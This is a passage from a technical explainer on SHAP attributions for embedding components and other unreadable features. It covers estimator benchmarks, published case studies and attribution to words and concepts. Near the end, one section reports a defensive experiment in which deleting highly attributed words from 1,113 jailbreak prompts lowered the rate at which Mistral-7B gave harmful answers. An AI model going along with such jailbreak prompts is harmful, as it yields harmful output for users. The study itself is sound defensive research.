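Grouping components can help. Suppose the lender's model takes the five loan features together with the letter's embedding, and the lender treats all 768 components as one feature called "letter". Rotating the embedding no longer affects its attribution, because every coalition contains either the whole vector or none of it. Leaving the letter out also makes sense, because the background supplies the complete embedding of another applicant's letter. An attribution of −9 to "letter" doesn't show which sentences lowered the model's output, but the applicant can understand it. Opitz and colleagues describe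 a finer division, in which developers train separate blocks of components to reflect stated aspects of a text, such as negation. They say the individual components still aren't interpretable on their own.

Other uses of attributions don't require the components to have names. An engineer who wants smaller embeddings, to save storage or speed up a search, can average the absolute attributions over many texts and delete the components with the lowest averages. Other axes would give a different ranking, but that doesn't matter here because the engineer is deleting columns from the vectors as they are stored. Attributions may also help locate faults, such as a bug that sets one component to a huge value, because that component may suddenly dominate the predictions.

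For pruning, though, the ranking has to beat random deletion, which works surprisingly well. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact* (Takeshita, Takeshita et al., 2025) tested six text encoders on 26 tasks and found that removing up to half of the components at random lowered performance by less than 10%. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita et al., 2026) cites evidence that random deletion does little harm until it removes at least 70% of the vector. Choosing components carefully can allow many more to be removed on some tasks. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning, two or three components of BERT, an older language model, did nearly as well as all of them on every task except one. The researchers chose those components by their accuracy on validation data, which an engineer can measure without computing Shapley values.

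## How accurate the estimates are: numerical benchmarks

An engineer who uses KernelSHAP to attribute a prediction to embedding components, for pruning or for finding a fault, needs to know how close its estimates are to the exact Shapley values. Researchers test this on games whose exact values they can compute. They fix the number of coalitions an estimator can evaluate, run it on many predictions or repeatedly on one prediction, and average the squared differences between its attributions and the exact values.

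The exact values can come from several sources. A film review cut down to 14 tokens has 16,384 coalitions, few enough to evaluate them all. Tree SHAP gives exact marginal values for tree models with many more features. Some researchers build artificial games whose Shapley values follow from a formula. Others run a sampling method until its estimates stop changing and use the result as the reference. This is reasonable if the method is consistent, as KernelSHAP is, meaning that its estimates converge on the Shapley values as the sample grows.

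### Bias and variance

Lundberg and Lee's 2017 tests were small. They explained one input to a decision tree that used all 10 of its features and one input to a tree that used only 3 of its 100, with 200 repeats at each sample size. They followed a single feature in each tree, and their finding that KernelSHAP needs fewer model evaluations than feature-by-feature estimation comes from these tests. They also ran KernelSHAP with a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero, which suits a tree that doesn't use 97 of its features. The tests are weak evidence about a classifier that uses all 768 components of an embedding.

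In 2021, Covert and Lee measured how much of the error in the estimates came from bias and how much from variance. Bias is the gap between the average of many runs and the true value, while variance measures how widely the runs scatter around their average. The mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. They explained a single prediction of a person's income from census data 250 times, and nearly all of the error was variance. They then checked 100 predictions from each of three datasets. With 256 coalitions per run, the bias on the census data was zero to four decimal places and the variance was 0.0007.

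Nobody had proved that KernelSHAP was unbiased, so researchers built a version that provably is. The original method calculates the table A, which records how often features appear together, from the sampled coalitions. The unbiased version uses the frequencies expected over all possible samples. On the census data, the unbiased version's variance was 0.0208, about 30 times that of the original. On a German credit dataset, it needed over 1,200 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

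A small additive game shows why. Suppose income is worth 6 points, savings 4 and postcode 0, with no interactions. The sample contains income alone, savings alone, postcode alone, and income with savings. The original regression fits all four values exactly and returns 6, 4 and 0. The unbiased version returns 7.83, 6.33 and −4.17. Income and savings each appear twice in the sample and postcode only once, and the unbiased version cannot correct for this because it ignores the sample's own counts. Its errors would average out over many samples, but a user normally runs the method once.

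Mayer and Wüthrich later pointed out that the original KernelSHAP cannot strictly be unbiased, because there is always a chance that a random sample won't give a unique answer. This hardly matters in practice, where the main source of error is variation between runs, which a larger sample reduces.

### When to stop sampling

KernelSHAP's variance is inversely proportional to the number of coalitions sampled, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. Covert and Lee observed this rate in their experiments, and Mayer and Wüthrich proved it for large samples. In a four-player game, the spread in the estimates over 1,000 runs closely matched the value from their formula, even with only 256 coalitions sampled per run.

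Covert and Lee used the rate to design a stopping rule. The program splits the sample into batches, computes attributions from each batch, and uses their spread to estimate the standard deviation of each combined attribution. It stops when the largest standard deviation is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions.

Suppose a model with 40 features has attributions from −15 to +4. The program stops when the largest standard deviation falls to 1% of that range, or 0.19. If the largest is still 0.57 after 1,000 coalitions, three times the target, the program can forecast that it will need nine times as many coalitions, or 9,000 in total. In tests, these forecasts were somewhat too high at first and improved as sampling continued.

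The batches also provide a confidence interval for each attribution. Without one, a user who runs KernelSHAP once cannot tell directly whether an attribution of −12 might have been −9 with another random seed.

### Sampling coalitions in pairs

Evaluating every sampled coalition together with its complement reduces the scatter with little extra computation. In the earlier three-feature KernelSHAP example, income alone is worth 4, which gives a first estimate of 4 for its attribution. The complement, savings with postcode, is worth 2, and adding income brings the total to 10, which gives a second estimate of 8. The average is 6, income's exact Shapley value. For savings, the same calculation gives 2 and 6, and their average of 4 is also exact. Postcode gets the remainder of the 10 points, which is 0, so two pairs of coalitions are enough to find all three values in this game.

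This works because the only interaction is the 4-point bonus that income and savings earn together. Income gets none of the bonus if it joins before savings and all of it if it joins after, so its fair share is half. More generally, Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that if no interaction involves more than two features, paired KernelSHAP is exact once it has d − 1 sufficiently varied coalitions and their complements.

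The rule fails for interactions among more than two features. The first lending example, with income, savings and years in job, included a three-way effect of 3 points. Pairing income alone with its complement gives (6 + 11 − 6)/2 = 5.5, but income's Shapley value is 5. The pair gives income half of the three-way effect instead of a third, so an accurate answer needs more pairs. A user can check for such interactions by running the paired fit on different sets of coalitions, because the answers will differ between at least some sets if any are present.

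Fumagalli and colleagues gave a more general explanation in 2026. They split any game into an odd part and an even part. For a coalition S with complement S′, these are

odd part = [v(S) − v(S′)]/2

even part = [v(S) + v(S′)]/2

Income alone has a value of 4 and its complement has a value of 2. The even part is therefore 3 for both coalitions, and the odd part is 1 for income and −1 for its complement. As the fever and cough example showed, only the odd part affects the Shapley values. If the sample includes income alone but not its complement, the regression cannot separate the 1 from the 3, and the 3 acts as noise. If every sampled coalition is paired with its complement, the regression splits into two independent fits, one for each part, and the even part has no effect on the attributions.

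With pairing, 1,000 evaluations provide only 500 independent draws, and no theorem guarantees that pairing always helps. But across four datasets, Covert and Lee found that paired KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 14 times fewer samples than the unpaired version, and about 9 times fewer on average. Fumagalli and colleagues also found paired sampling more accurate on every dataset where they compared the two.

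### The estimators of 2025 and 2026

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, derived a single error formula that covers most of these methods. For one attribution estimated from n independently sampled coalitions,

mean squared error ≈ (1/n) × Var[ρ(S)/q(S) × (v(S) − h(S))]

Here ρ(S) is the weight of coalition S in the Shapley formula, q(S) is the probability of drawing it, and h is an approximation to v that the method uses, openly or implicitly. The error depends on how much of v the approximation leaves unexplained. For the unbiased version of KernelSHAP, h is 0, so the whole of v contributes to the scatter. For KernelSHAP itself, h is the best additive formula, so only the interactions contribute. Most of the newer estimators use a better h or a better q:

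- LeverageSHAP keeps KernelSHAP's additive formula but draws every coalition size equally often, which matches how much each coalition can influence the fit.
- PolySHAP adds terms for groups of features to the formula. The number of terms grows quickly, and so does the time needed to fit them.
- RegressionMSR trains boosted decision trees to predict v from which features are present. It calculates the trees' exact Shapley values, then corrects them using the trees' errors on the sampled coalitions.
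- OddSHAP also trains trees, but uses them to choose a limited number of interaction terms. It then fits a regression with only odd terms, because even ones cannot affect the answer.

Fumagalli and colleagues, who developed OddSHAP, compared these methods on eight games, explaining 30 predictions in each. The table shows their mean squared errors for five of the games, in millionths. Permutation sampling, an older method, averages each feature's contribution over random orderings of the features. FFD-RD evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that no interaction involves five or more features. The estate, cancer and NHANES models take tabular data; NHANES is a US health survey.

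| | Review, 14 tokens | Estate, 15 features | Image, 16 patches | Cancer, 30 features | NHANES, 79 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalitions evaluated | 1,440 | 1,722 | 1,705 | 2,281 | 5,864 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 750 | 28,000 | 120 | 22,000 | 47,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 620 | 5,300 | 120 | 110 | 3,500 |
| LeverageSHAP | 77 | 340 | 35 | 32 | 620 |
| PolySHAP, up to three features | 80 | **0.32** | 38 | 40 | – |
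| RegressionMSR | **31** | 13 | **10** | 300 | 240 |
| FFD-RD | 1,600 | 1.8 | 530 | **0.64** | – |
| OddSHAP | 46 | 0.51 | 13 | 4.2 | **58** |

Errors are comparable only within a column, since each model's output has its own units. On NHANES, OddSHAP's error is about 11 times smaller than LeverageSHAP's and 60 times smaller than permutation sampling's. If permutation sampling's error falls at the usual rate, in inverse proportion to the number of coalitions, it would need roughly 350,000 coalitions to match OddSHAP's error with 5,864.

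OddSHAP has the best average rank over the eight games, but RegressionMSR is more accurate on the review and the image, PolySHAP on the estate data and FFD-RD on the cancer data. FFD-RD's accuracy depends heavily on the type of model. Fumagalli and colleagues found that interactions of more than five features were negligible in their tree models but still substantial in the two neural networks, where FFD-RD did badly. With fewer than about ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of its trees, which makes it only about as accurate as RegressionMSR or LeverageSHAP. With very large budgets, OddSHAP's own fitting becomes slow, because the time grows with the cube of the number of coalitions unless the user caps the number of terms.

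Liu and colleagues used their formula to design another estimator, EASE, which also improves q. It uses a fifth of its budget to find the coalition sizes that its approximation predicts badly, then samples those sizes more often. On six benchmarks, it had the lowest error for most budgets. Its lead was clear on images and on valuing sources of training data, but smaller on three tabular tasks, including NHANES, where RegressionMSR came closest. Liu and colleagues do not list OddSHAP among the competitors, so it is not yet clear whether EASE or OddSHAP is better.

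The choice between sampling orders and sampling coalitions is also less clear than the table suggests. Mayer and Wüthrich tested a game with five features, two of which did not interact with the other three. A single random order and its reverse gave the exact attributions for both, including −0.8153 for the first, which paired KernelSHAP estimated at −0.8593 from 100 random samples. But the same pair of orders gave the fourth feature 1.48, when the exact value was 0.60. In a game with ten features, a pair of orders was more precise than a pair of coalitions but took 20 evaluations instead of 2. With the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP was more precise.

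### Whose Shapley values are the right answer

The two NHANES benchmarks use different value functions. Fumagalli and colleagues fill in absent features from 50 background rows, while Liu and colleagues replace each absent feature with its mean. Even if both groups explained the same model, an estimator could match the exact Shapley values on both benchmarks and still give the same person two different explanations. A low error shows only that the estimator comes close to the Shapley values for the value function the researchers chose, not that using means was a sensible way to represent missing health data.

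The players in both groups of benchmarks are tokens, image patches, table columns and artificial players, but not embedding components. A researcher could easily add an embedding by training boosted trees on its components, computing the exact Shapley values with Tree SHAP, and scoring every estimator against them. But even a perfect score would not help anyone understand what a given component represents.

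### The cost for 768 components

By default, KernelSHAP uses 3,584 coalitions to explain a 768-component embedding. With 100 background rows, each explanation requires 358,400 model queries, which take about six minutes at a millisecond each. A small classifier working on large batches would be much faster, since the embedding model does not have to run again. Memory may be a tighter limit, because the altered inputs contain about 275 million numbers, or 2.2 gigabytes at eight bytes each.

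This default provides fewer than five coalitions per component, while the games in the table had between 74 and 115 per feature. At 100 per component, the same explanation would take 76,800 coalitions and 7.68 million queries, or just over two hours at a millisecond each. OddSHAP would not use its regression with fewer than 7,680 coalitions. These figures assume that the results carry over from much smaller games. The largest game in the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues has 101 features, and the artificial games Liu and colleagues tested have at most 160 players.

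Having many components also makes it harder to say what counts as accurate. If the attributions range from −0.05 to +0.05, the 1% stopping rule allows a standard deviation of 0.001. A component whose true attribution is 0.001 would then come out negative in about one run in six. When a prediction is spread over hundreds of components, many attributions may be this small. The rule might identify the few components that matter most but leave the order of the rest largely to chance. An engineer who deletes the lowest-ranked components should therefore check that the ranking is stable across seeds, or average it over many texts.

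The amount of sampling needed depends on the classifier. Linear classifiers and boosted trees need none with Linear SHAP and Tree SHAP, respectively. Logistic regression counts as linear if the user explains the log-odds instead of the probability. For other classifiers whose input components interact only in pairs, 767 varied coalitions and their complements are enough if the user switches on pairing and switches off the selection of ten features. The total of 1,534 is well below the default of 3,584. A neural network with interactions among more than two components has no such guarantee, and the only way to know whether 3,584 coalitions are enough is to measure the scatter in the estimates.

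## How SHAP has been used on inputs people cannot read: reports from practice

Even a precise attribution is useful only if someone can do something with it. Several researchers have published SHAP analyses of embedding components or other unnamed columns, and these give some idea of who can. The evidence has weaknesses. Researchers chose which analyses to publish and mostly judged their own explanations, and none of the papers below compares people who saw the attributions with people who did not. But the papers report what went into the model and what SHAP returned, so we can check whether the conclusions came from the attributions.

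### The origin of Hindi words

Hindi often has two words for the same thing, one from Sanskrit and one that came through Persian, such as *dharma* and *mazhab* for "religion". *The power of context* (Bakowski, 2026) tested whether the way people use a word still reveals its origin. The study represented each of the 270 words in 135 such pairs by a Word2Vec embedding with 200 components. Word2Vec learns a word's embedding from its neighbours in a large body of text, here five words on each side. A random forest classified the words by origin with an average accuracy of about 88% over 100,000 random splits into training and test words.

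No component stood out in the SHAP analysis. The attributions to the strongest one ranged from −0.10 to +0.06. If these are in units of probability, as is usual for a random forest, that component never moved a prediction by more than ten percentage points. Bakowski concludes that the predictive information is spread fairly evenly across the embedding. This may be right, but a random forest tends to draw on many columns anyway, because each split can use only a random subset of them. In scikit-learn, the library used in the study, the default is 14 columns out of 200. The attributions could also be spread differently if the embedding's axes were rotated. Bakowski adds that the SHAP analysis confirms that the embeddings capture word origin, but that was already clear from the 88% accuracy.

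A linguist learns much more from the forest's errors, which can be found without SHAP. The forest often misclassified everyday words such as *pānī* (water) and *sapnā* (dream), but reliably classified the words for nation, religion and army. It also made more errors on common words than on rare ones. For example, *desh* accounts for about 98% of the combined uses of two words for "country", but the forest often misclassified it and reliably classified the rarer *mulk*. Bakowski suggests that common words appear in more varied contexts, which carry less information about origin. Other linguists can dispute this explanation or test it on new words. When Bakowski repeated the experiment on a second collection of texts, the lists of most misclassified words overlapped considerably.

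The most useful result for an engineer also did not require SHAP. Bakowski retrained the forest on fewer components and found that the first 50 gave an accuracy slightly above 80%, and that adding more improved it only slowly. Random sets of about 50 components did similarly well. SHAP could not have established this, because its attributions describe the forest trained on all 200 components, not how well a new forest would do with 50.

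### Shared components in a health model

SensorFM, the model in *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, turns a day of smartwatch or fitness tracker readings into an embedding. Its developers trained it on data from five million people, then fitted a separate linear model, called a head, for each of 35 tasks, such as predicting a person's weight or score on a depression questionnaire.

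The researchers used SHAP to compare tasks by measuring how similar their attributions to the embedding's components were. Weight and body mass index had similar attributions, as did two scores for heart disease risk. These results are a useful check, since finding no link between weight and body mass index would suggest a fault. The researchers also found links between sleep problems and stress, and between insulin resistance and depression.

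This seems a sensible use of unnamed components. An engineer can see that two heads rely on component 217 without knowing what it represents, and might use that to decide which tasks to train together. Because the heads are linear, the angle between their weight vectors would give a similar comparison that doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

A doctor learns less from the link between insulin resistance and depression. It might be worth investigating, but it does not show whether the two heads share information about sleep, heart rate or movement. The link could also come from body weight, because the embedding reflects body mass index and either head could use that. To find out, the researchers would have to go back to SensorFM's 34 input sensor signals, which include steps, skin temperature and time in deep sleep. They could treat each signal's whole day as one feature and divide the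 prediction among the 34 features.

The paper also found that heads that took demographic features, such as age, alongside the embedding relied less on those features with larger versions of SensorFM. People can interpret this finding because it treats the embedding as a single block.

The developers also asked four clinicians to rate health summaries written by a language model. The clinicians preferred summaries based partly on SensorFM's predictions to ones written without them. But the language model received the predictions without the attributions to components, so the ratings are not evidence that the SHAP analysis helps clinicians.

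### V14 and the fraud analyst

A widely used public dataset contains 284,807 card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent, made by European cardholders over two days in September 2013. To protect confidentiality, the publishers released the time and amount of each transaction but replaced the other original variables with 28 principal components, V1 to V28. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (2019), an early paper that used this data, acknowledges having no information about what the components meant.

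Peer-reviewed papers have still ranked the components by SHAP value. In *Enhancing credit card fraud detection with a hybrid approach*, Gamal, Younis and Makram (2026) explained two models that each combine several classifiers. V12 and V14 ranked highest in both, with a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.08 each, and V17 came third. Gamal and colleagues advise organisations to focus their monitoring on these three components and say the analysis supports regulatory compliance. But a bank could not calculate V14 for its own customers, because this requires the withheld variables and their PCA weights.

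The ranking also explains models whose performance on real fraud is uncertain. Gamal and colleagues report that both models found all 56,841 frauds in the test data, but the whole dataset contains only 492, so nearly all of the test frauds must be artificial. The researchers balanced the data with SMOTE, which creates new frauds by interpolating between real ones, and they seem to have done this before setting the test data aside. Without balancing, the first model caught 72% of frauds.

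In *Applying explainable artificial intelligence to interpret supervised ensemble learning models*, Awad, Hamza and colleagues (2026) tried to interpret the components. Their LightGBM model, which uses boosted trees, relied most on V4, V14, V8 and V18. They suggest that a high V4 might indicate risky merchants or an abnormal frequency of transactions, and that a low V14 might indicate a sudden drop in a customer's activity. The data cannot confirm or refute these guesses. They also misread Time, a named column, taking the link between its low values and fraud as a sign that fraud happens at off-peak hours, such as late at night. Time counts the seconds since the first transaction in the file, so low values mark the start of the two-day sample.

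Their random forest caught as many frauds as LightGBM, 81 of the 98 in the test data, but SHAP seemed to show it relying mainly on V1 and Time. Awad and colleagues conclude that the forest may be more fragile, because fraudsters would have to change only a few behaviours to evade it. A simpler explanation may be a plotting mistake. Time and V1 are the first two columns of the file. Recent versions of shap return separate attributions for each class, and passing both sets to the summary plot can produce a chart of only the first two columns. If that happened here, the mistake would have been hard to notice because nobody has expectations about a column called V1. Readable names might have exposed it, since a fraud expert would have doubted a good model that ignored nearly everything about a transaction.

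Some of the ranking is probably real. *Enhancing credit card fraud detection with a stacking-based hybrid machine learning approach* combined several importance measures other than SHAP and ranked V17, V14 and V12 highest. But an analyst looking at a suspicious transaction has to decide what to ask the customer, and a large attribution to V14 does not help with that. *Hybrid feature selection framework for enhanced credit card fraud detection* says that SHAP gives financial institutions actionable information. That claim is more plausible for some of the other features in its five datasets, such as age and transaction amount.

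Rankings are more useful to engineers. The stacking paper compared models with 10, 17 and all 30 features, and found that 17 gave the best balance between accuracy and computation. *Financial Fraud Detection Using Explainable AI and Stacking Ensemble Methods* (2025) used SHAP to select the most influential columns in a different dataset, which had more than 590,000 transactions and hundreds of features. Many of those columns also had unclear meanings, and there were too many to examine by hand. An engineer can check a selection like this by measuring how well the smaller model performs.

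A simpler model does not help an analyst who cannot interpret its inputs. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), a critique of card-fraud studies, argues that researchers overuse deep networks on this data. It recommends giving simple models the components along with their powers and products, and says these models can remain interpretable. But an analyst who cannot interpret V4 or V14 cannot interpret their product either.

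Unlike most embedding components, V14 has a definition. Whoever ran the PCA knows which variables went into it and with what weights, and could get a readable explanation by treating the PCA as part of the model. KernelSHAP would then hide and reveal the original variables, recompute V1 to V28 for each altered transaction, and record the model's output. Outsiders cannot do this. *A deployment-derived online banking fraud detection inference-log dataset*, a newer release, also contains only V1 to V28, the amount and the time. According to its documentation, nobody can recover the earlier variables, such as a change in account balance, from the components.

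### Named features that people could not use

Readers can also fail to understand features with plain English names. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) describe five projects in which they introduced models to experts with no training in machine learning.

In one project, child-welfare screeners decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A linear model with more than 400 features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the researchers showed the screeners how much each feature contributed to the score. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the model or the type of explanation. Some features had clumsy wording, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Others, such as whether the family received food aid, seemed to have nothing to do with abuse. One expert noticed that missing birth dates for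 both parents lowered the risk score, and could not imagine how that would protect a child. As with the message headers in the newsgroup posts, the expert could notice this only because the feature had a name.

Zytek and colleagues used SHAP to explain predictions of complications after heart surgery to six clinicians with an average of 17.5 years' experience. The clinicians found summary features, such as mean heart rate, harder to interpret than the original recordings. Security analysts also found the raw data more useful. Their model used features such as the number of failed domain lookups to detect malware that contacts its operators through constantly changing domain names, but the analysts needed the raw logs to investigate specific domains. Satellite operators needed to know which readings were real and which the software had filled in. In online education, by contrast, the most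 useful features were broad concepts such as "participation", which combine several measurements.

These are developers' accounts of their own projects, so they cannot show how common each difficulty is or whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. Zytek and colleagues found little better evidence when they reviewed 106 machine-learning papers that mentioned interpretable features. Only 30 offered a definition or a measure, and only one measured interpretability by testing users.

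Zytek and colleagues drew on their projects to list properties that a feature can have. Several examples below come from their imaginary model that predicts a car's top speed.

| Property | Meaning | A feature that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | "x12" |
| Human-worded | Has the wording the reader would naturally use | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
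| Meaningful | The reader has reason to think it bears on the outcome | Parents' missing birth dates |
| Abstract concept | Combines measurements into an idea the reader uses | Horsepower |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | A "quality" score of unknown origin |
| Simulatable | The reader can recompute it from the raw data | "Test grade over time", with no formula |
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome | The car's colour |
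| Model-compatible | Has a format the model accepts | Colour as a word, in a linear regression |
| Model-ready | Has the exact form used in training | Horsepower before rescaling |

Feature x12 in the car example is predictive, model-compatible and model-ready, which is all an engineer needs to train a model, but it has none of the first five properties. The same is true of component 217 of the applicant's letter. The lender can trace it to the letter, and can recompute it from the letter with the embedding model, without learning what it measures. Zytek and colleagues also count principal components as unreadable unless they come with an explanation of the variables behind them.

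They recommend undoing some of the model's data preparation before showing an explanation. Rescaled incomes can go back to pounds, and separate yes/no columns for each category can become one entry. Changing the units for display does not change the attributions, but merging columns can. In a linear model, such as the one for child welfare, the merged entry's attribution is the sum of the columns' attributions. When features interact, as in the first lending example, that sum can differ from the merged entry's Shapley value. To get the Shapley value, the software then has to hide and reveal the columns together when it computes the attributions.

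## Attributing to words and concepts instead: experiments on models

Software cannot turn an attribution to component 217 of an embedding back into words, as it can turn a rescaled income back into pounds. For text, the user has to make readable units the players and then compute the embedding from them. LIME and SHAP allow this because the user chooses both the units and the mapping from them to the model's input.

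### Putting the embedding inside the value function

For the lender's letters, the mapping deletes the absent sentences and runs the embedding model on the rest. The classifier then scores the resulting vector:

v(S) = classifier(embedding(letter with only the sentences in S))

A letter of 12 sentences has 4,096 coalitions, few enough to evaluate all of them. Each coalition needs only one run of the embedding model, because deleting a sentence requires no background rows, but that run is much slower than running the classifier. The attributions add up to the difference between the letter's score and the score of an empty letter. They also don't depend on the embedding's axes, because rotating the embedding and adjusting the classifier to match leaves every v(S) unchanged.

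These attributions explain the embedding model and the classifier together. If the sentence about a repayment plan gets an attribution of 0, the embedding may lack that information, or the classifier may not use it. An engineer would have to examine the two models separately to find out which.

The user still has to choose the size of the units, and this choice can change the attributions. Suppose a score rises by 1 only if "never", "missed" and "payment" are all present. Each word gets 1/3, so "missed" and "payment" get 2/3 between them. If the user treats "missed payment" as one player, there are only two players, and the score rises only if both are present, so each gets 1/2. The phrase's attribution falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the model and the letter are the same.

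The unanimity games used to prove uniqueness show when this happens. If an interaction worth *c* involves *a* words inside the group and *b* players outside it, the words get a total of *c* × *a*/(*a* + *b*) as separate players, while the group gets *c*/(1 + *b*) as one player. These are equal only if *a* = 1 or *b* = 0, so a gap can arise only from interactions that join at least two of the group's words to at least one player outside it. Interactions between just two words therefore never cause a gap.

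### Words and sentences as players

*Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) explains a score from FinBERT, a language model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT gave about 0.94 to a statement that the company reported strong earnings for this quarter. Chen and Guo filled in absent phrases from a neutral statement they wrote, which scored −0.04. The attributions were 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter", which add up to the 0.98 difference between the two scores.

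An analyst can check this answer against what she knows about financial language. Chen and Guo also prove that if a word scores at least as high as its replacement in every context, its attribution cannot be negative. This is because the Shapley formula then averages only zero or positive differences. But the condition fails if some contexts reverse a word's effect, as "not" does to "strong".

Such reversals are common in language. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that attribute to single words give positive values to both "never" and "fails", yet hiding "never" turns the score negative. Some invented scores show how this can happen:

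| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2 |
| "never" | −3 |
| "fails" | −3 |
| Both | 3 |

Each word lowers the score by 5 if it joins first and raises it by 6 if it joins second, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. As with fever and cough, the attributions don't show that the two words matter mainly as a pair.

SPEX reports the pair by rewriting the scores as a sum with one term for each group of words. It adds a group's term if an even number of the group's words are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. In this example, the constant term and the terms for the single words are all −0.25, while the term for the pair is 2.75. Kang and colleagues argue that a language model's output usually depends on a small number of large terms, most of them for groups of fewer than five units. SPEX finds these terms by choosing which words to hide according to an error-correcting code,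 which engineers use to recover messages from noisy signals. It can handle about 1,000 words or sentences, whereas earlier methods for interactions could handle only about 20.

With 100 units, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the language model, according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). KernelSHAP's default would be 2,248. SPEX's number of runs grows by only about half between 100 units and 1,000, but *ProxySPEX* describes 20,000 runs as prohibitive for large models.

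ProxySPEX hides random sets of words and trains boosted trees to predict the model's output from the words that remain. It then converts the trees into the same kind of sum that SPEX uses. This works because when a group of words has a large term, the smaller groups made by dropping one of its words tend to have one too. In 20 examples from two tasks, over 80% of those smaller groups did. On film reviews and image captions, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs as well as SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs.

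The captioning test used CLIP, which turns an image and a caption into embeddings and compares them. The players were 60 to 85 image patches and words. The output depended on the two embeddings, whose components people can't interpret, but the explanation assigned values only to the patches and words.

### What a faithfulness score measures

Both groups measured faithfulness by hiding random sets of units and checking how well the explanation predicted the model's output. Their score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for an explanation that always predicts the average. Kang and colleagues report an improvement of up to 20% over attributions to single units. Butler and colleagues report an improvement of 15% to 25% over LASSO, a linear regression that shrinks small coefficients to zero. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of the comparison because its R² had been below 0 in the earlier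 tests.

Correct Shapley values can have a negative R². In the game where three words are worth 1 only together, the exact values are 1/3 each. Adding them gives 2/3 for each pair of words, but the true value is 0, and their R² over all eight coalitions is about −0.9. An ordinary linear regression gives each word 1/4 and has an R² of 0.43, but its coefficients do not add up to the score being explained. Random hiding removes about half the words in a typical test, whereas the Shapley kernel gives most weight to nearly empty or nearly full coalitions. The R² results are good evidence that interactions matter in these models, and that a user who wants to predict the effect of deleting many words should not add up Shapley values.

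Kang and colleagues also compared SPEX with human annotations in HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX's most important interactions tended to contain them. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations don't record which sentences work together, so it is doubtful whether they match the kind of explanation SPEX gives. Agreement with annotators is also weak evidence that SPEX is faithful to the model, because the marked sentences are the ones a person would need, and a language model might have answered partly from what it learned in training.

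### How to hide a word

Nearly all these results depend on what replaces an absent word. SPEX and ProxySPEX insert a mask token, a placeholder that models like BERT learn to fill in during training. Llama models, which both papers also tested, are not trained to do this. *TokenSHAP* (2024), which estimates the importance of each token in a prompt by random sampling, deletes absent tokens instead. This can make a prompt ungrammatical, and a language model may respond to the bad grammar as well as to the missing meaning.

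Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, compared several ways of hiding words. Their method, ConceptX, treats only content words, such as nouns and verbs, as players. It deletes the absent words or replaces them with antonyms or with neutral words chosen by GPT-4o mini. For each coalition, the language model writes a response, and v is the similarity between that response and the original, measured with sentence embeddings. The embeddings only score the output, so nobody has to interpret their components.

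ConceptX is inspired by the Shapley value but doesn't compute it exactly. A word's importance is the average similarity over sampled coalitions that contain the word, minus the average over those that don't. If all coalitions are equally likely, each word in the three-word game gets 1/4 instead of its Shapley value of 1/3, so the attributions add up to 3/4.

In one test, Amara and colleagues tried to stop prompts from tricking Mistral-7B into giving harmful answers. They deleted the word with the highest attribution from each of 1,113 prompts, ran the model again, and had another model judge the new answers.

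| How the deleted word was chosen | Attacks that still succeeded |
|---|---|
| No word deleted | 46.3% |
| At random | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 31.2% |
| ConceptX, neutral replacement | 28.1% |
| ConceptX, deletion | 24.2% |
| Asking GPT-4o mini | 23.3% |

This is fairly direct evidence that the attributions identify words that affect the model. It also suggests that the right way to hide a word depends on the change the user plans to make. The deletion version of ConceptX did better when the test deleted words, but the deletion and neutral versions tied at about 31% when the researchers replaced the chosen word with an antonym. However, GPT-4o mini picked slightly better words than either version without computing any attributions, and adding a reminder to behave responsibly reduced successful attacks to 22.3%.

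The sentiment test is weaker evidence of fidelity. Amara and colleagues asked Gemma or Mistral for the sentiment of a film review, removed the word with the highest attribution, and measured the change in sentiment with a separate RoBERTa classifier. A large change shows that the word affects RoBERTa's classification, but the word may not be why Gemma or Mistral gave its answer. TokenSHAP did best among the attribution methods on Gemma, with a mean change of 0.333 against 0.297 for the best version of ConceptX. The researchers suggest that Gemma relies on words such as "not" and "without". ConceptX doesn't score these words, so it can miss negation.

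They also wrote 240 instructions that ended by telling the model it was a woman or a man, to test whether an explanation would pick out the gender word behind a stereotyped answer. ConceptX ranked that word first or second in over half the cases on each of the three models tested, while TokenSHAP did so in under 10%. Some of this gap comes from the number of players. For example, a random ranking would put the gender word in the top two 40% of the time among five content words, but 10% of the time among 20 tokens. The comparison with random scores used tokens, so it didn't correct for this. The test also assumes that the gender word caused the answer.

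### When only the vector is available

If the original text no longer exists or the embedding model is private, the software cannot delete a word and recompute the vector. It may still be possible to learn a map from vectors to readable features if someone has labelled other examples with those features. The map usually works in only one direction. For example, a network can detect whether a person in a photograph is smiling, but the photograph cannot be reconstructed from the label "smiling".

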